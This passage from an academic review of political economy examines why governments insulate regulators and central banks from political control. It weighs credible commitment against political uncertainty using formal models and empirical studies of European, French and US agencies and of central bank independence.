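| 50% | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The party insulates the agency if its chance of holding office is below 70% against the moderate rival, or below 90% against the feared one. Even a party that usually wins may therefore give up control of an agency if it is frightened enough of what the other side would do.

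The party may even accept an agency that works very badly. If c rises to 1.2, the insulated policy is worth −0.2, so the party would rather have no policy. But if the only alternative is to risk the feared rival's policy, the party still insulates whenever its chance of holding office is below 80%. This is Moe's argument in an extreme form. The model assumes, however, that insulation always holds, and a party would give up less for protection that a determined successor might break.

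The model also leaves out how the two sides respond to each other over many elections, which *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2002) examines. Where there are few veto players, a statute offers little protection, but each group can leave the other's programmes alone as long as the other does the same. This arrangement is easiest to sustain when elections are close, because each group then expects to need the other's restraint. In the working-paper version of the paper's model, if each group values the next period at 90% of the present one, evenly matched groups will cooperate when keeping both programmes is worth at least 55% as much to each as having only its own. A group that wins 80% of the time will cooperate only if the figure is at least 82%. Where there are many veto players, insulation protects a policy, but only groups with poor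 electoral prospects find it worthwhile. De Figueiredo concludes that the conditions for insulation are rare and that electoral competition is not a primary cause of inefficient agencies.

He also criticises Moe's choice of cases. Environmental and consumer groups had usually been out of power, so they had strong reason to protect what they won during a brief period of influence. Moe did not ask whether business groups, which expected to win again, would have accepted the same drawbacks.

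De Figueiredo uses early radio regulation as an example of a coalition that had little to fear from opponents. By the mid-1920s, stations were interfering with one another's signals, and broadcasters, listeners and religious groups all wanted the government to allocate frequencies. The broadcasters were well organised, and nobody with opposing interests seemed likely to displace them. In 1927 Congress created a Federal Radio Commission and gave it few instructions beyond serving the public interest. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced it in 1934, had similarly broad powers, and the courts had only a limited right to review its decisions.

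This fits the inequality, with p close to 1. But radio was also new and changing fast, so Congress may have been unable to write detailed rules even if it had wanted them. The FCC's members also had no statutory protection against dismissal, but this is even weaker evidence. The Supreme Court took a broad view of the president's power to dismiss officials in 1926 and did not uphold for-cause protection for commissioners until 1935. Congress may have left this protection out of the 1934 law because it expected the courts to strike it down.

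### Parties that expect to return

In many democracies, a party that loses office can expect to return within a few years. The agency it insulated will then resist the party's own ministers. If the party governs for most of the agency's life, the insulation will mostly constrain the party itself, so it seems a strange way to protect a policy from rivals.

The inequality already allows for this if p is the share of years the party expects to be in office. Suppose a party expects to govern for sixteen of the next twenty years. With a moderate rival and c = 0.6, leaving the agency uninsulated is worth 16 − 4 = 12 over the whole period, while insulating it is worth 20 × 0.4 = 8. The party is better off keeping its controls, and the political uncertainty explanation predicts that it will. The objection is correct about this party, but it refutes only the cruder claim that any party facing elections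 will insulate its agencies.

With the feared rival, the four years out of office count as −20, so leaving the agency uninsulated is worth 16 − 20 = −4, while insulation is still worth 8. The party therefore binds itself for sixteen years to prevent what its rival would do in four. This can be reasonable if the harm is hard to repair. A government may need only one term to sell off a forest or disperse a team of specialists, and a party that returns to office afterwards cannot simply restore them.

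The model probably somewhat overstates the appeal of insulation to frequent winners. It uses the same c in every year, but a party misses its lost control mainly when it is in office, so a party that is nearly always in government loses more from insulation than one that seldom is. A party that cares more about the next few years than about later ones should also give them more weight when estimating p. If such a party expects to lose next year and return four years later, it may want more protection than one would expect from its long-run share of office.

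Some groups do not expect to return to power, because their numbers or wealth are declining. For them p falls over time, and what they can enact now may be the best they will ever get. In *From classical to progressive liberalism*, Foster and Warren use a related idea, that power shifts among social groups, to explain how bureaucratic agencies gained broad political support.

This flexibility makes the explanation harder to test. If a party with excellent prospects insulates an agency, a defender can always say that the party must have greatly feared its rival. If a weak party doesn't insulate one, the defender can say that the drawbacks of insulation must have been too great. Researchers therefore have to measure replacement risk separately from the agency's design, for example by how often governments have changed hands and how far apart the parties were.

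## Where the two explanations part and where they merge

Fear of losing office is hard to measure, but the two explanations also make different predictions about things that are easier to observe, such as the wording of a statute or how the opposition voted on it.

| Question | Credible commitment | Political uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the creators want to bind? | Themselves | Their successors |
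| Who must believe the promise? | People whose decisions depend on it, such as investors | Nobody, as long as the agency survives |
| What does the agent want? | Something different from the creators | The same as the creators |
| What is the mandate like? | Short and clear | Crowded with procedure |
| Do rivals consent? | Often, since they would face the same temptation | Rarely, since the insulation is aimed at them |
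| Which incumbents act? | Strong ones, who expect to stay | Weak ones, who expect to lose |

Britain's telecommunications regulator, Oftel, shows how hard it can be to tell whom an agency's creators wanted to bind, because the same statute could serve two purposes. Levine and colleagues saw Oftel partly as a way to reassure BT's shareholders. Gilardi quotes a different account by the political scientist Steven Vogel, in which Conservative leaders wanted regulators that a Labour government could not easily capture.

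Investors are the clearest example of an audience that has to believe a promise. In *Politically Induced Regulatory Risk and Independent Regulatory Agencies*, Strausz (2017) recounts how threats in 2006 to hold back €3 billion of investment in fast broadband led the German government to exempt Deutsche Telekom from regulation. The European Court of Justice ruled against the exemption in 2009, out of concern for the independence of national regulators. A coalition that wants to protect a wetlands agency has no such audience to persuade and only needs to make the agency hard for its opponents to dismantle.

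Central bankers are the usual example of an agent whose aims differ from the government's. *The Unending Search for Monetary Salvation?* describes them as conservative people whose "fraternal social habits reinforce their views". A government that fears it will give in to temptation wants such people, while a union that has won a workplace safety agency wants inspectors who think as it does. But either explanation could account for appointing an inspector who cares more about safety than the politicians who created the agency do. It may be more revealing to see whether the creators themselves later quarrel with the agency, as Rogoff expected governments to do with a conservative banker.

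A short mandate helps outsiders see whether the agency is keeping the promise. Anyone can compare the inflation rate with a law that tells the central bank to keep prices stable, but few investors could follow the hearings and appeals that Moe described at OSHA. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of European Union legislation to study why governments delegate powers to the European Commission and found, surprisingly, that statutory constraints were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. He was not testing political uncertainty, but his result suggests that governments may have created even a heavily constrained agency because they needed credibility.

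Two American laws from 1970 show the difference in how rivals behave. Business groups resisted the law that created OSHA, but Democrats and Republicans both supported the Postal Reorganization Act, which moved the power to set postage rates from Congress to a new commission.

The last row of the table concerns the creators' prospects of holding power. A government that expects to stay in office will have to deal with sceptical wage earners and investors itself, so it gains directly from being believed. Britain's Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, days after winning a landslide, so it seems unlikely that it was preparing for defeat. The political uncertainty explanation expects insulation mainly from groups that seldom hold power, and Gilardi reports that a later study by de Figueiredo supported this prediction.

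### Why turnover matters to both explanations

Suppose a company is considering spending 100 million on a power line and can recover the money only if the government keeps electricity prices at the promised level. In one country, the government is certain to stay in office but has a 30% chance of giving in to voters and cutting prices. In another, the government would never break its promise but has a 30% chance of losing office to a party that wants lower prices. The company faces the same risk in both countries.

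A government that wants the power line built must therefore convince the company that its successors will keep the promise too. This gives it a reason to bind them even if it doesn't care what happens to electricity prices after it leaves office. So Gilardi treats frequent changes between governments with different preferences as a kind of time inconsistency, which increases the demand for insulation under both explanations.

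Strausz (2010), in *The Political Economy of Regulatory Risk*, seems to argue the opposite, that uncertain elections make the time inconsistency problem less important because the politicians who make a promise may not be in office when there is a temptation to break it. The two claims are compatible if they concern different people. Turnover makes politicians worry less about their own future temptations, but it makes investors worry more about what whoever is in government will do.

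Gilardi suggests a way to distinguish the explanations despite this overlap. If governments insulate agencies to make their promises credible, insulation should increase steadily with turnover, because each change of government threatens the promise. If they insulate agencies to bind their rivals, insulation should increase with turnover at first, but decrease when turnover is so fast that ousted parties soon return. The table illustrates this with three invented countries, each with a governing party considering an agency that will last twenty years.

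| Turnover | Changes of government | Years the creators govern | Years their rivals govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| Occasional | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Rapid | 5 | 10 | 10 |

An investor would look at the number of changes, which rises from 1 to 5. The governing party would care more about how long its rivals will be in power, which rises from 2 years to 14 and then falls to 10. With rapid turnover, the agency would bind its creators for as long as it bound their rivals. Gilardi's European data do show insulation rising and then falling.

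The test is clever, but insulation could fall at high turnover for other reasons. One is that closely matched groups may restrain each other, as de Figueiredo described, and so have less need for insulation. The steady rise is also less certain than it sounds. Investors who see a new government every few years may doubt that the agency's protections will last, and the government would then gain little by creating one.

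### Two parties that cannot trust each other

In Strausz's model, two rival parties both want an independent agency. The government regulates a monopoly, and only the company knows whether its costs are high or low. Both parties care about consumers and the company's profits, but the "business party" gives profits more weight than the "consumer party". An election with an uncertain result decides which party regulates the company.

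Because the regulator can't see its costs, an efficient company can pretend to have high costs and keep the difference as profit. The regulator can make this less attractive by ordering a company that reports high costs to produce less. The less a party values the company's profits, the more it will reduce output to prevent them.

Suppose consumers value the first unit at 100 and each further unit at 1 less, and that the company's cost per unit is equally likely to be 20 or 40. If α is the weight a party gives to profits, Strausz's formula for the output of a high-cost company becomes

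output = 60 − 20 × (1 − α)

The consumer party, with an α of 0.1, orders 42 units, and the business party, with an α of 0.9, orders 58. In this example, a party's expected loss is a quarter of the square of the gap between the actual output and the output it wanted.

| Arrangement | Output | Consumer party's loss | Business party's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer party regulates | 42 | 0 | 64 |
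| Business party regulates | 58 | 64 | 0 |
| Either, with equal chances | 42 or 58 | 32 on average | 32 on average |
| Agency with an α of 0.5 | 50 | 16 | 16 |

Before the election, both parties would rather have 50 units for certain than leave the matter to voters. But if they only promised each other to order 50, the winner would gain 16 by breaking the promise, and the loser would lose a further 48, so neither party's promise is credible. They can solve this by creating an agency before the election and writing an α of 0.5 into its statute.

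The agency prevents the winner from breaking a promise, as in the credible commitment explanation. But if the parties knew who would win, there would be no promise to break, because the winner would have no reason to compromise. Even a consumer party with a 90% chance of winning would expect to lose only 6.4 without an agency, so it would reject any agency that ordered more than about 47 units. Strausz contrasts this motive with the wish to insulate a policy from one's successors. That wish is strongest when a party is certain to lose, but such a party would have nothing to offer in Strausz's bargain.

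The result does not depend on the straight-line demand in this example. With other shapes of demand, one party may prefer uncertainty, because swings in policy also change average output. In the 2010 version of the model, Strausz thought the parties might then agree only to reduce the swings, for example by letting the winner choose the agency's chair, and he suggested this as a reason why many agencies are only partly independent. The 2017 version shows that an efficient bargain always removes the swings completely, so partial independence needs another explanation, perhaps that real bargaining is costly.

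A regulator who stays through changes of government may also be a better target for bribery. In a related model from *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* (Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, 2007), the company can make a corrupt deal with an independent regulator before the election, knowing that the regulator will keep the job whoever wins. This makes corruption more expensive to prevent, but in the model the benefit of steadier policy is larger.

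Strausz illustrates his argument with the postal reform of 1970 but offers no statistical test. Until then, the Postmaster General had a seat in the president's cabinet and usually lost the job when the other party won the presidency. Congress set postage rates, and a mail-order company illegally gave money to a senator's campaign to oppose an increase in 1967. The reform gave the power to set rates to a five-member commission, with no more than three members from one party. The parties also bargained over the purpose of the postal service and rejected a presidential commission's advice to run it for profit.

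The case fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. The 1970 postal strike was so disruptive that President Nixon declared an emergency and called in troops, which would have pushed both parties towards some kind of agreement. Nixon was also a Republican facing a Democratic Congress, so almost any postal law would have needed support from both sides. The model also assumes that the parties cannot take power back from the agency after the election, and Strausz admits that the theoretical basis for this assumption is unclear.

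### An incumbent who wants a strict central banker

Economists have also combined the two explanations for central banks. In a 1995 model by Alberto Alesina and Roberta Gatti, parties disagree about inflation, so elections make the economy less predictable, and an independent bank removes this uncertainty. In *Independent Central Banks*, Ferré and Manzano added taxes and public spending and found that how well the bank keeps prices stable depends on how conservative it is compared with the parties and on which party people expect to win.

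The parties in these models care about policy, whereas Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, assume that politicians care only about winning elections. An incumbent appoints a central banker for two terms before anyone knows how competent the incumbent is. Lower competence then raises both unemployment and inflation. Voters infer the incumbent's competence from the unemployment rate and decide whether to replace the incumbent with a challenger of unknown competence. The banker sets inflation freely, and everyone knows how much the banker dislikes it.

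A strict central banker, or hawk, helps the incumbent in two ways. Voters know that an incompetent government makes the bank more tempted to create inflation. A hawk resists that temptation, so keeping a mediocre incumbent looks less harmful. A hawk also makes the challenger look riskier, because if the challenger turned out to be incompetent, the hawk would let unemployment rise, whereas a softer banker would allow more inflation to save jobs. The incumbent therefore wants a hawk to limit inflation if it wins and to leave more uncertainty about unemployment if it loses.

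Dziuda and Pflueger derive the lowest competence at which voters re-elect the incumbent, where average competence is 0:

threshold = −u − √(u² + (h / (1 + h))² × σ²)

Here h is the weight the banker puts on inflation, σ measures how much politicians vary in competence, and u is the ideal unemployment rate relative to the rate under an average government. Like the paper's graphs, the table uses u = −2 and σ = 1 and assumes that competence follows a bell curve.

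| Banker's weight on inflation | Spread of unemployment under a challenger | Lowest competence re-elected | Chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.06 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.15 | 56% |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | −0.24 | 59% |

The incumbent's chances keep improving as the central banker gets stricter, so the incumbent wants one who cares only about inflation. Voters would benefit from a strict banker, but not from one that extreme.

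The same incumbent may still press the bank to cut interest rates before an election. In an extension of the model, the incumbent can secretly push up inflation to make unemployment look lower. Voters expect this and allow for it, so they aren't fooled, but the incumbent is still tempted to try. Dziuda and Pflueger give the example of Ronald Reagan, who reappointed the well-known hawk Paul Volcker as chair of the Federal Reserve in 1983, even though his team had at least once pressed Volcker not to raise rates before an election.

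In Dziuda and Pflueger's model, a central bank with a strict mandate makes incumbents more likely to stay in office, so strict mandates and political stability should go together. This reverses an older prediction. In 1994, the economist Alex Cukierman argued that a government that expects to lose office will prefer a conservative central bank because it constrains the next government, which implies that unstable countries should have the most independent banks.

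Dziuda and Pflueger tested this on 91 elections in twenty developed countries between 1980 and 1998. They scored each central bank by how much priority its charter gave to price stability, and a score one standard deviation higher went with a re-election rate 7.5 percentage points higher. In the countries that adopted the euro, incumbents' chances also improved more where the change had made the bank's mandate stricter. They say these results agree with their model but do not establish cause and effect. The first comparison is weaker than 91 elections suggests, because each country has a single score from the 1970s for all its elections, so the test in effect compares twenty countries that differ in many other ways.

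The model also begins with a bank that is already independent, so it may explain why an incumbent would choose a hawk or support a strict inflation target, but not why a government would give up control of interest rates in the first place. It does show that a government that fears losing office can insulate an agency for a reason that has little to do with protecting its policies from its successors.

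### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A country's average rate of turnover is weak evidence of what a particular government expected. Gilardi acknowledges this problem in his comparison of regulators, which uses each country's average replacement risk from 1960 to 2000 rather than the risk when it created each agency. Researchers therefore need to find out when the government decided to insulate the agency. The date when the law took effect can be misleading, because ministers may have made the decision years earlier, when their electoral prospects were different.

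They also need to know what the government expected at that date, including the party's chances of returning to power after a defeat. Opinion polls are better evidence of this than the next election result, since governments sometimes win elections they expected to lose. Political uncertainty does not easily explain why a government far ahead in the polls would insulate an agency, unless it greatly feared its rivals. A government that was certain to lose could have been trying to bind its rivals, but it might also have been trying to reassure investors who could see the same polls.

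Private records such as cabinet minutes, letters and diaries can help to distinguish these motives, because they may show whether ministers were discussing investors or the opposition. Public speeches are less useful, since a government that wanted to constrain its opponents would probably still talk about credibility. Private records can also mislead, because a finance minister who believed in credible commitment might have won over colleagues by warning them what the other party would do.

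Votes in the legislature show whether rivals consented. Votes against the law fit an attempt to bind them, although oppositions also vote against laws for many other reasons. Support from both parties could mean that they wanted to reassure investors or had made a bargain like the one in Strausz's model. The amendments rivals proposed may be more informative than the final vote. Opponents who tried to make the agency's head easier to dismiss probably saw the insulation as a threat, while those who accepted the protections and argued about the agency's goals were probably negotiating over a policy they too wanted to last.

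## Do governments that fear losing office insulate regulators more?

Regulators in Western Europe tend to be more insulated in countries where power often passes between parties with different aims. But the evidence for this pattern is weaker than it first appears, and research on France and on the United States gives it only limited support.

### Regulators in seventeen European countries

Gilardi used his index of formal independence to find out why European regulators differ so much. In his data, electricity and telecommunications regulators score about twice as high on average as what he calls social regulators, which cover food safety, medicines and the environment. Scores are also much lower in Germany and Switzerland than in Britain, Ireland, France and Sweden.

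To test the political uncertainty explanation, he calculated replacement risk for each year by multiplying two numbers. The first is how quickly governments fall, or 1 divided by how long they last. The second is how much the government's left-right position varied over seven years. If governments last two years and their position varies by 0.6, the risk is ½ × 0.6, or 0.3. The second number matters because a country can change governments often without changing its policies much. Italy's governments in the late 1970s were short-lived, but their party make-up hardly changed, so there was little reason to fear a policy reversal.

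Gilardi then averaged the yearly figures from 1960 to 2000, which gave each country a single number between 0.03 and 0.57. In his simplest model, a regulator in a country with an average level of veto players has an expected score of

score = 0.047 + 0.324 (if it regulates a utility) + 0.220 (if it regulates finance or competition) + 1.489 × risk − 1.899 × risk²

The two sector terms measure how much higher a regulator in each sector scores than a social regulator in the same country. The credible commitment explanation predicts both gaps, and it predicts a larger gap for utilities because of their sunk costs.

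The squared term allows the effect of replacement risk to reverse once the risk is high enough. The turning point is 1.489 / (2 × 1.899), or about 0.39.

| Replacement risk | What it adds to the score |
|---|---|
| 0.03 (the most stable country) | 0.04 |
| 0.25 (about average) | 0.25 |
| 0.39 (the turning point) | 0.29 |
| 0.57 (the highest in the data) | 0.23 |

Moving from the most stable country to the turning point therefore raises the expected score by about 0.25. That is close to the 0.22 gap between social regulators and finance and competition regulators, and somewhat smaller than the 0.32 gap between social regulators and utility regulators. On these figures, the effects supporting the two explanations are similar in size.

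But both explanations predict the rise. Only the fall at high levels of risk favors political uncertainty over credible commitment, and that fall is just 0.06. The fall also depends on how Gilardi measured veto players. His main model uses the average of three existing measures. When he ran the same kind of model with each measure separately, the bend in the curve was statistically clear with only one of them. With the measure by the political scientist George Tsebelis, the curve would not turn down until a risk of about 0.64, higher than in any of the countries. Insulation would then keep rising with risk throughout the data, as credible commitment predicts.

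The 106 cases also contain at most seventeen different values of replacement risk, because all the regulators in a country share the same one. Gilardi allowed for this in his margins of error, but it's still hard to tell from seventeen values whether the relationship is curved.

The 23 cases with no separate regulator all score 0, which is another difficulty, so Gilardi also tried a two-stage model. The first stage estimates what leads a government to create a separate regulator, and the second estimates what determines how independent it is. Replacement risk matters in the first stage, but in the second only the difference between utilities and everything else remains. Perhaps governments that fear losing office are more likely to create regulators but don't give them stronger protections than other governments do. Gilardi puts little trust in the model, because it works badly when both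 stages use nearly the same factors. Still, some of the 0.25 rise may come from the difference between having a regulator and having none.

Countries with more veto players have less independent regulators. The expected independence score falls by about 0.20 from the country with the fewest veto players to the one with the most. Research on central banks has found the opposite pattern. Both credible commitment and political uncertainty can explain the result for regulators, because veto players make policy harder to change even without an independent agency.

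### European law and copying between countries

Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, followed the same countries and sectors year by year from about 1950 to 2002, a period in which governments created 77 independent regulators. He used each year's replacement risk to get closer to what governments faced when they created each regulator. He treated a country's long-run average of this risk as a rough guide to how soon a defeated government could expect to return.

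The table gives his estimates of the chance that a government would create a regulator in a given year. He set the other conditions differently for different topics, so readers can compare the two figures in a row but not, for example, the privatisation row with the European law row.

| What changes | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement risk goes from low to high: few veto players, slow return to office | 1% | 7% |
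| The same: few veto players, quick return | 3% | 6% |
| The same: many veto players, slow return | 2% | 4% |
| The same: many veto players, quick return | 4% | 3% |
| The government privatises a utility | 4% | 14% |
| The government opens a utility market to competition, few veto players | 0% | 10% |
| A European telecommunications directive must be put into national law | 3% | 42% |
| The share of such regulators that already exist goes from 10% to 90% | 3% | 33% |

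The risk of being replaced has the largest effect where a new government could easily change policy and the old one would be out of office for a long time, as the political uncertainty explanation predicts. But when the risk is high and there are few veto players, the chance that a government insulates a regulator is 7% if it would be out for long and 6% if it would soon be back. If fear of rivals were the motive, one would expect a bigger gap. Gilardi calls the picture somewhat ambiguous.

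The rows on privatisation and competition support the credible commitment explanation, since both reforms depend on private investors. The estimates also show that opening a market made a new regulator more likely under left-wing governments than under right-wing ones. That would make sense if investors trusted left-wing governments less, so those governments had to do more to reassure them.

Some of the high scores for utilities may reflect compliance with European law rather than each government's own wish to reassure investors. The 1997 European directive required member states that still owned much of a telephone company, or controlled it, to separate its regulation from its ownership. Eight of the fifteen members still held a majority of the shares in their national operator in 1999. The directive did not mention independent agencies, but Gilardi thinks it made them compulsory in practice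 for most members. Credible commitment could still explain the directive itself. A state that owns one telephone company and writes the rules for its competitors is tempted to favour its own, and the governments that agreed to the directive may have wanted to stop one another from doing so.

The last row of the table suggests that governments copy one another. Gilardi argues that independent regulators gradually became the normal way to organise regulation, and that some governments may have adopted them mainly to look modern and legitimate, whether or not they worked. His evidence is that governments were more likely to create a regulator when more regulators already existed. But the number of regulators grew over time, so any other influence that spread during the same period could look like copying. His model reduces this problem by allowing for a general upward trend, though it would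 not account for a sudden burst of influence in the 1990s, such as from international advisers.

Copying would explain the later regulators much better than the first ones, because somebody had to create a regulator before others could imitate it. The main results, on replacement risk, privatisation and opening markets, all remain after Gilardi allows for copying, and he concludes that copying added to these motives but did not replace them. However, if he counts only existing regulators in the same field, governments are no longer clearly more likely to create regulators for finance and competition than for social matters.

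Still, copying makes the evidence for both explanations weaker than the number of agencies suggests. If a government took most of its electricity law from a neighbour, the long terms that law gives regulators are mainly evidence of the neighbour's worries. Twenty similar agencies may then provide only a few independent pieces of evidence.

### Independent authorities in France

Comparing agencies within one country avoids some of these problems, because the agencies share a constitution and party system. *Credible commitment, political uncertainty, or policy complexity?* (Elgie and McMenamin, 2004) compares 33 French bodies that the country's highest administrative court had listed as independent authorities. They include the stock exchange commission and the electricity regulator, but also a council against doping in sport, a commission on telephone tapping and a cinema ombudsman.

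Elgie and McMenamin gave each authority a score between 0 and 1. The cinema ombudsman scored lowest, at 0.17, and the broadcasting and telecommunications regulators scored highest, both at 0.87. They tested whether the score depended on credible commitment, political uncertainty or the complexity of the subject.

Their measure of political uncertainty is higher if the next compulsory election was due soon when the government created the authority, if France had held many elections in the previous ten years, and if many of those elections had moved power between left and right. It describes the situation when the authority was founded, unlike a forty-year average.

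They found no sign that political uncertainty mattered. The estimated effect is close to zero but very imprecise (−0.026, with a standard error of 0.43). Given the uncertainty scores they list, the data are also consistent with a change of about 0.2 in either direction for an authority in the middle of the scale. That is almost as large as the effect of turnover in Gilardi's comparison of countries, so the French study contradicts his result less strongly than it seems to. There may also be an error in the measure, since the telecommunications regulator has an uncertainty score of 0.77 in a worked example but 0.12 in the table of scores.

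Regulating a newly opened market did make a difference. They estimated that having this task would raise an authority's score of 0.50 to about 0.73. Complexity, measured by the share of board members legally required to have relevant expertise, had a weaker effect. Elgie and McMenamin (2005), the published version of the paper, reports the same two positive findings.

The result on markets fits the credible commitment explanation, but only half of each score measures how free an authority's members are from politicians. The other half measures the authority's powers, including granting licences and imposing penalties. A telephone regulator needs both of these powers to do its job, whatever the government's reasons for insulating it, so the scores may partly reflect the work these authorities do.

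Elgie and McMenamin suggest that political uncertainty made no difference because most of these bodies are too obscure for politicians to fight over. They counted the words in *Le Monde* articles that named an authority in the headline. The broadcasting regulator averaged 209 words a month and the data protection commission 46, while the other 31 averaged 4.4. If they are right, the political uncertainty explanation might still hold for agencies that decide elections or anger voters. They could not test this because only two of the authorities were well known.

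Elgie, in *Why Do Governments Delegate Authority to Quasi-Autonomous Agencies?*, looked at the timing more simply. If governments insulated agencies just before they expected to lose, new authorities would cluster in the last year before an election. Of 31 authorities created since 1958, six date from the twelve months before a scheduled parliamentary election. Since parliaments last up to five years, chance would produce about six. The test is weak because some governments approach an election confident of winning, and others know years earlier that they are in trouble.

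The parliamentary debates are more revealing. The Socialists created a broadcasting authority in 1982, a right-wing government replaced it in 1986, and the Socialists proposed another replacement when they returned to office in 1988. The presidents of the Republic, the National Assembly and the Senate would each choose the same number of members. The Socialists held two of those three posts, and the opposition accused them of seeking a lasting majority on the new body. The Socialists had just won an election, so they were hardly preparing for an imminent defeat, but the opposition clearly thought they were trying to bind their rivals.

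In the 1999 debate on the electricity regulator, by contrast, the responsible minister called the regulator "indispensable" to the credibility of opening the market. Members of the opposition tried to give it more powers, and the government refused. The opposition members would have had little reason to try this if they had seen the regulator as a trap for themselves. The refusal suggests that the government wanted investors to trust the new market without giving up much control over it. In this case, European law required a regulator separate from the electricity companies but not one independent of ministers.

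### Insulation as a way to avoid blame

Ministers might also insulate an agency so that voters blame somebody else for unpopular decisions. If electricity bills go up, a minister can say the regulator set the price. But this excuse is much less convincing if the minister could have reversed the decision, which gives ministers a reason to give up control as well as delegate the work. This reason could apply even if ministers had no need to reassure investors or guard against political rivals.

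The desire to avoid blame could produce some of the evidence for the political uncertainty explanation. An unpopular government is more likely to lose office and also has more to gain from avoiding blame. If it creates a regulator, a researcher who looks only at replacement risk will count the decision as an attempt to bind the government's rivals.

Elgie found very little evidence of blame-shifting in France. One French scholar had compared politicians to Pontius Pilate washing his hands, but cited no particular case. In the debates on broadcasting and electricity, the opposition never accused the government of trying to escape responsibility. Ministers would not admit to such a motive, but their opponents had good reason to allege it.

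Differences between sectors are weak evidence about whether governments insulate regulators to shift blame. Contaminated food and dangerous medicines can badly damage a minister, yet food and medicines regulators have lower independence scores on average than electricity regulators. However, voters also get angry about electricity prices. Blame-shifting may well explain why some agencies are insulated, but there is no good evidence that it explains the general pattern in Europe.

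### When Congress and the president differ

In a parliamentary system, the governing parties usually control both the ministries and the legislature, so they worry mostly about rivals who might replace them. In the United States, one party may control Congress while the other holds the presidency. Presidents appoint the heads of most agencies and can direct much of their work, so a congressional majority may want to insulate a new agency from the sitting president as well as later ones.

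In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), Lewis tested this on agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He recorded each agency's place in the government and whether it had four other features that limit a president's control, such as fixed terms or a board with several members. He expected members of Congress to want more insulation when they disagreed with the president, and to consider who was likely to be president in future. He also expected presidents to get the designs they preferred when Congress was too divided to act.

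Lewis used divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers, as a proxy for disagreement. He used the president's approval rating as a proxy for the chance that the president would stay in office, and the size of the House majority as a proxy for Congress's ability to agree. He found that divided government made insulation more likely, but only if the House majority was large enough.

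Legal scholars came to cite this as a general finding that divided government produces independent agencies. In *The Genesis of Independent Agencies*, Corrigan and Revesz (2017) pointed out that the empirical support came from a single study. They assembled data on 68 agencies created by statute between 1887 and 2015 and concluded that the data did not support the claim.

Lewis (2018), in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, accepts some of their criticism. He had treated fixed terms as equivalent to for-cause removal protection, had not tested for-cause protection directly, and had published his estimates without showing how uncertain they were. His new estimates suggest that divided government starts to raise the chance of insulation once the majority holds somewhere between 57% and 63% of House seats (roughly 248 to 274 of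 435). About a fifth of the cases in his data had majorities that large. But for four of his five measures of insulation, he can't rule out that divided government has no effect at all.

His objections to the rival data are also strong. When Congress wants an ordinary agency, it often gives the executive a new task and leaves the president or a department head to set up the office. A list of agencies created by statute therefore misses many that have no insulation. Corrigan and Revesz also left out agencies that no longer existed in 2015, and insulated agencies are more likely to survive. As a result, 53 of their 68 agencies have some insulation, which makes it hard to see what distinguishes the others. Some of their dates are also odd, such as 1995 for the Social Security Administration, which was created in the 1930s and only left the health department in 1995.

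Lewis argues that their own figures support his view. When the president's opponents control the Senate, increasing their majority from 50% to 60% of the seats raises the chance that a new agency has an insulating feature by 25 to 36 percentage points. The starting chance is about 33%, so the change could double it.

Wood and Bohte (2004), in *Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design*, start from the idea that a coalition can design an agency to make its policies harder for later politicians to change. Their data cover the original designs of 141 agencies created between 1879 and 1988, which avoids confusing the original law with later amendments. But Congress created all of these agencies by law, so the data probably also underrepresent agencies with little insulation.

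Divided government might also lead to insulation through compromise. A president and a hostile Congress usually need each other's consent to pass a law, so they may settle on an independent agency, much as the parties did over the postal service in 1970. If this were the main reason, insulation should become less common as the opposition's majority grows, because a large majority has less need to compromise. Lewis estimates that it instead becomes more common, which suggests that Congress was imposing insulation on presidents and not just bargaining with them. This is only modest evidence, because the estimates are so uncertain.

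## Why central banks were made independent

Central banks are the usual example of credible commitment, partly because economists worked out the theory with inflation in mind. Defenders of the explanation often cite the lower inflation that countries with independent central banks tend to have. This is evidence about what independence does, but governments may have had other reasons for granting it. A government that insulated its central bank to constrain its opponents might lower inflation as a side effect, while one that wanted to reassure investors might fail to lower it.

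### Independence and low inflation

In a 1993 article, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation a year. New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged about 8%. Alesina and Summers found no clear relationship between independence and growth or unemployment, so countries seemed able to keep inflation low without slower growth or higher unemployment.

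The economist Adam Posen objected that independence might not be the cause of low inflation. Lenders lose money when inflation erodes the value of what they are owed, so a financial industry with enough political influence can press for both low inflation and an independent central bank. Germany might then have had low inflation whatever its central bank's legal status. Posen measured the industry's influence indirectly, for example by whether banks could also deal in securities and whether the country was federal. Once he allowed for this influence, independence no longer predicted inflation. His measure is open to question, since federalism could affect inflation in ways unrelated to bankers. But Romelli (2022), in *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design*, cites other studies in which the link disappears after allowing for factors such as openness to trade, political instability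 or past inflation.

Following the same countries before and after they change their laws is more informative than comparing countries at a single time, which can't settle this dispute because countries differ in too many ways. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, followed 134 countries this way, using a score for formal independence that Romelli had compiled from central bank statutes since 1972. Because they compared each country with itself, a banking lobby that was always strong, or a public that always hated inflation, could not produce their result.

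They found that independence lowers inflation gradually. In advanced economies, raising the independence score from 0.25 to 0.75 reduces inflation by about 1.2 percentage points in the first year. Each year after that, the reform has the same direct effect and about 65% of the previous year's reduction carries over, so the total approaches 1.2 / (1 − 0.65), or about 3.4 points. Their calculations use a compressed scale so that a few countries with extreme inflation don't dominate. On the ordinary scale, the long-run reduction is about 3.7 points in advanced economies and about 10 points in developing countries. Most of the effect occurs within ten years.

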